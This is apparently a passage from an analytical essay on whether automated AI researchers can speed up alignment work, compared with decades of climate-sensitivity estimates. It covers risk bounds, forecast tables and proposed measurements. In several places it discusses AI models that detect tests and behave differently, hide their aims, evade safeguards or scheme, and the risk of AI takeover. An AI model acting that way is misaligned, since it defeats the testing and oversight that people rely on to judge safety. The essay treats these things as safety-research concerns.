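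The claim about climate is well supported for computing but less so for labour. The range of estimates for climate sensitivity narrowed in 2020 partly through reading and argument, which automated researchers would supply, although the specialists also needed newer cloud observations. A critic could also call climate sensitivity a hand-picked example, since added computing did sharpen weather forecasts. The example is a useful guide only to questions with the same difficulties, above all the lack of a quick, independent way to check answers.

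Alignment has these difficulties when researchers must judge a system before anyone can safely use it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, while alignment researchers rely on stand-ins such as honesty tests. The best objection is that researchers can align increasingly capable models in small steps. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, evidence about the current one is a good guide to the next. In the August study of ten alignment failures, the best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger than the one it was developed on.

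Automated safety work can also finish early when success is easy to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who had taken part in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system and met the goal in October, almost three months ahead of its target date.

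Given these successes, the claim about scarce inputs applies only to harder questions. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended, hard-to-supervise research. The steps between models may also become larger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

The most contested part of the argument is whether automation can supply the missing checks. *Automation collapse* gives a reason to doubt that it can. If researchers validate automated alignment work by testing it, people still have to establish safety themselves, much as they would for human-written methods. Cotra described a related dilemma to 80,000 Hours: checking everything slows the research, but relying on unchecked work could give AI systems the power to take over.

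The best reply is that labour can produce some of the missing evidence in alignment research. Developers can train a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether their tests catch it, and automated researchers could do this hundreds of times. Climate scientists can't build a second Earth with a known climate sensitivity to check their methods in the same way.

Anthropic's risk report, which draws on the company's experience with adversarially designed training, concludes that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. Four claims support this conclusion, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Like the 2020 climate assessment, the report combines these weaker judgements into a firmer one, and how much firmer it can be depends on how independent they are. Training hundreds more flawed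 models could strengthen one of the four claims, but would not remove an error that all four share.

The conclusion applies to only some forecasts. Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman researchers in 2027 but say companies are not on track to align them. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. Neither forecast assumes that labour produces alignment progress at a fixed rate. The argument counts mainly against the "big" claim and the critical period that some people infer from it.

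It also seems risky to call any AI forecast too optimistic after the past two years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected slower progress. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. But these forecasts were about AI progress in general, and faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for alignment. A forecaster could therefore underestimate progress in capabilities and still be too optimistic about alignment.

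### How the two cases differ

Alignment researchers have several advantages over climate scientists. They can copy a model, change one part of it and run both versions on the same test, and many of their experiments finish within hours. They can also examine the model's internal activity at every step, while climate scientists have few measurements of past clouds.

Climate scientists have to model clouds as they are, but AI developers can also choose a design that is easier to check, for example by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

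The main disadvantage for alignment research is that the models it studies keep changing. Charney's group and the 2020 team studied the same planet, so each result could add to the last. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the effective computing available for AI grows about tenfold a year, which is the rounded-down product of yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms. Safety evidence may lose its value as models change at this rate. If researchers added one unit of evidence with every new model, and each new model made 40% of all earlier evidence irrelevant, the useful total would level off at 2.5 units. Automated researchers could raise that level by producing more evidence per model, but the total would still stop growing.

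Unlike a cloud, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The AI doing the research may, too, share blind spots with the AI it studies.

Alignment research has the greatest advantages over climate science on failures that researchers already know how to measure, and progress on those should be much faster than it was on climate sensitivity. The disadvantages could well outweigh the advantages when researchers try to judge a new kind of AI model overall. Climate scientists had 40 years to improve their estimate while the physics stayed the same, but alignment researchers have to study models that change.

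### When a bound is enough

A company can decide whether to release a model without a precise estimate of its risk. If it will accept a risk of at most 1%, an estimate of 0.01 to 0.5% is enough to approve the release, even though the upper limit is fifty times the lower one. An estimate of 2 to 3% is proportionally much more precise, but it would rule out the release. Climate policy has also depended partly on bounds. Even the lower limit of the 1979 range, 1.5 °C, implied substantial warming if carbon dioxide doubled.

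Automated researchers could very easily establish some bounds on a model's failure rate. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, researchers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such tests is below about 3/n. That bound is 1% after 300 tests and one in a million after 3 million. But more tests of the same kind reduce only sampling error, not structural uncertainty, because the bound applies only to situations like those tested. If the model can detect that it is being tested, its failure rate in real use could be far higher.

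Safety decisions depend on the upper limit on risk, and for climate sensitivity the upper limit was harder to establish than the lower one. Developers can reduce the upper limit by limiting the harm a misaligned model could do. If the chance of dangerous misalignment is at most 5% and safeguards would stop at least 80% of the resulting disasters, the risk of disaster is at most 1%. Anthropic argues from both the likelihood of misalignment and the strength of safeguards, although it calls harm from pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. The calculation holds only if safeguards are at least 80% effective against misaligned models that testing fails to catch. A model that can hide its aims from tests may also be unusually good at evading safeguards.

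It takes much less evidence to justify holding a model back than releasing it. One well-confirmed case of scheming could be enough to hold it back, but no number of clean tests proves that a model is safe. Automated research could therefore give a clear warning long before it could give reliable assurance of safety.

### A forecast with invented numbers

The formula for waiting time extends to work that speeds up by different amounts. Suppose that at today's pace alignment researchers would need ten years to reach a trustworthy safety assessment for very capable AI. Six of those years are coding and running experiments, which automated researchers do 50 times faster. Three are for choosing questions and judging evidence, which go 3 times faster. The last year is waiting, perhaps for outside groups to repeat a result or for a new model to build up a record in limited use. The total is then

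6/50 + 3/3 + 1 = 2.1 years

If everything ran 50 times faster, the work would take 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The fixed-rate forecast is too short by a factor of ten, even though 60% of the work does go 50 times faster.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives some grounds for treating the kinds of work separately. In March, Africa expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. AI would only about double the speed of turning a vague concern into a precise question, with no big change within 18 months. Africa expected strategic judgement to be automated last, and found that three of the five research agendas considered still lacked the right questions.

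The table varies the shares but keeps the same speeds:

| Experiments, 50 times faster (years) | Judgement, 3 times faster (years) | Waiting, no faster (years) | Total with automation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |

If the work involves three times as much judgement as waiting, as in the first example, it fits into a critical period of 12 months only if judgement and waiting together make up about a sixth of it or less. In the 2.1-year case, researchers would still finish nearly half the work in 12 months, which is 4.7 times today's pace. The argument from climate is therefore compatible with very rapid progress.

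Speeding up experiments further would save little in the 2.1-year case, but a new way of checking results would cut the total to 1.5 years if it turned two of the three years of judgement into work that experiments can settle. Africa likewise expects that new ways to check claims about alignment would do more than anything else to speed up work that now depends on judgement. Researchers could also judge evidence while they wait, which would cut the total to 1.1 years if the two overlapped completely. But if automated researchers produced enough material to double the work of judging it, the total would rise to 3.1 years.

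Capabilities would keep advancing during the assessment. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective computing would increase about 1.6-fold in 0.2 years but about 130-fold in 2.1 years. The assessment might then be out of date by the time researchers finished it.

Slower development would provide the calendar time that automation cannot. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project for roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Every case in the table would fit into that decade, provided safety research sped up and capabilities research did not.

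### Observations that would fix the shares

Companies could replace many of these invented numbers with measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate computing. Separate figures for alignment would be more useful for this forecast, because AI could do a large share of all AI research mostly by writing code for more capable models.

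OpenAI reports that over the last six months it examined, its agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI could calculate success only where it could establish the true outcome, so this figure leaves out many hard-to-supervise tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, but a short plan can take a lot of thought, so this does not measure how much of the planning people still do.

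To measure how much AI speeds up judgement, researchers could hide known errors in a collection of safety studies, then compare how quickly and accurately people assess the studies with and without AI help. Asking people how much faster they feel would not be enough. In an early METR trial that Cotra describes, software developers took longer with AI than without it.

Companies could measure waiting by recording the time from proposing a fix to confirming that it works in a released model, and how much of that time goes to experiments, reviews and outside replication. If the whole process shrank from months to days, the forecast's estimate of the share of time spent waiting would be too high.

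Researchers could also test how well evidence carries over from one model to the next. Before training a new model, they would publish predictions of how often it will misbehave in specified ways, then compare them with the results. With a new model every three months, they would get 40 comparisons per decade, far fewer than the 3,650 a daily weather forecaster gets, but enough to show whether their predictions were improving. The comparisons would have to include behaviour in real use as well as in tests. Even then, they would cover only misbehaviour that researchers had thought to predict and could safely observe.
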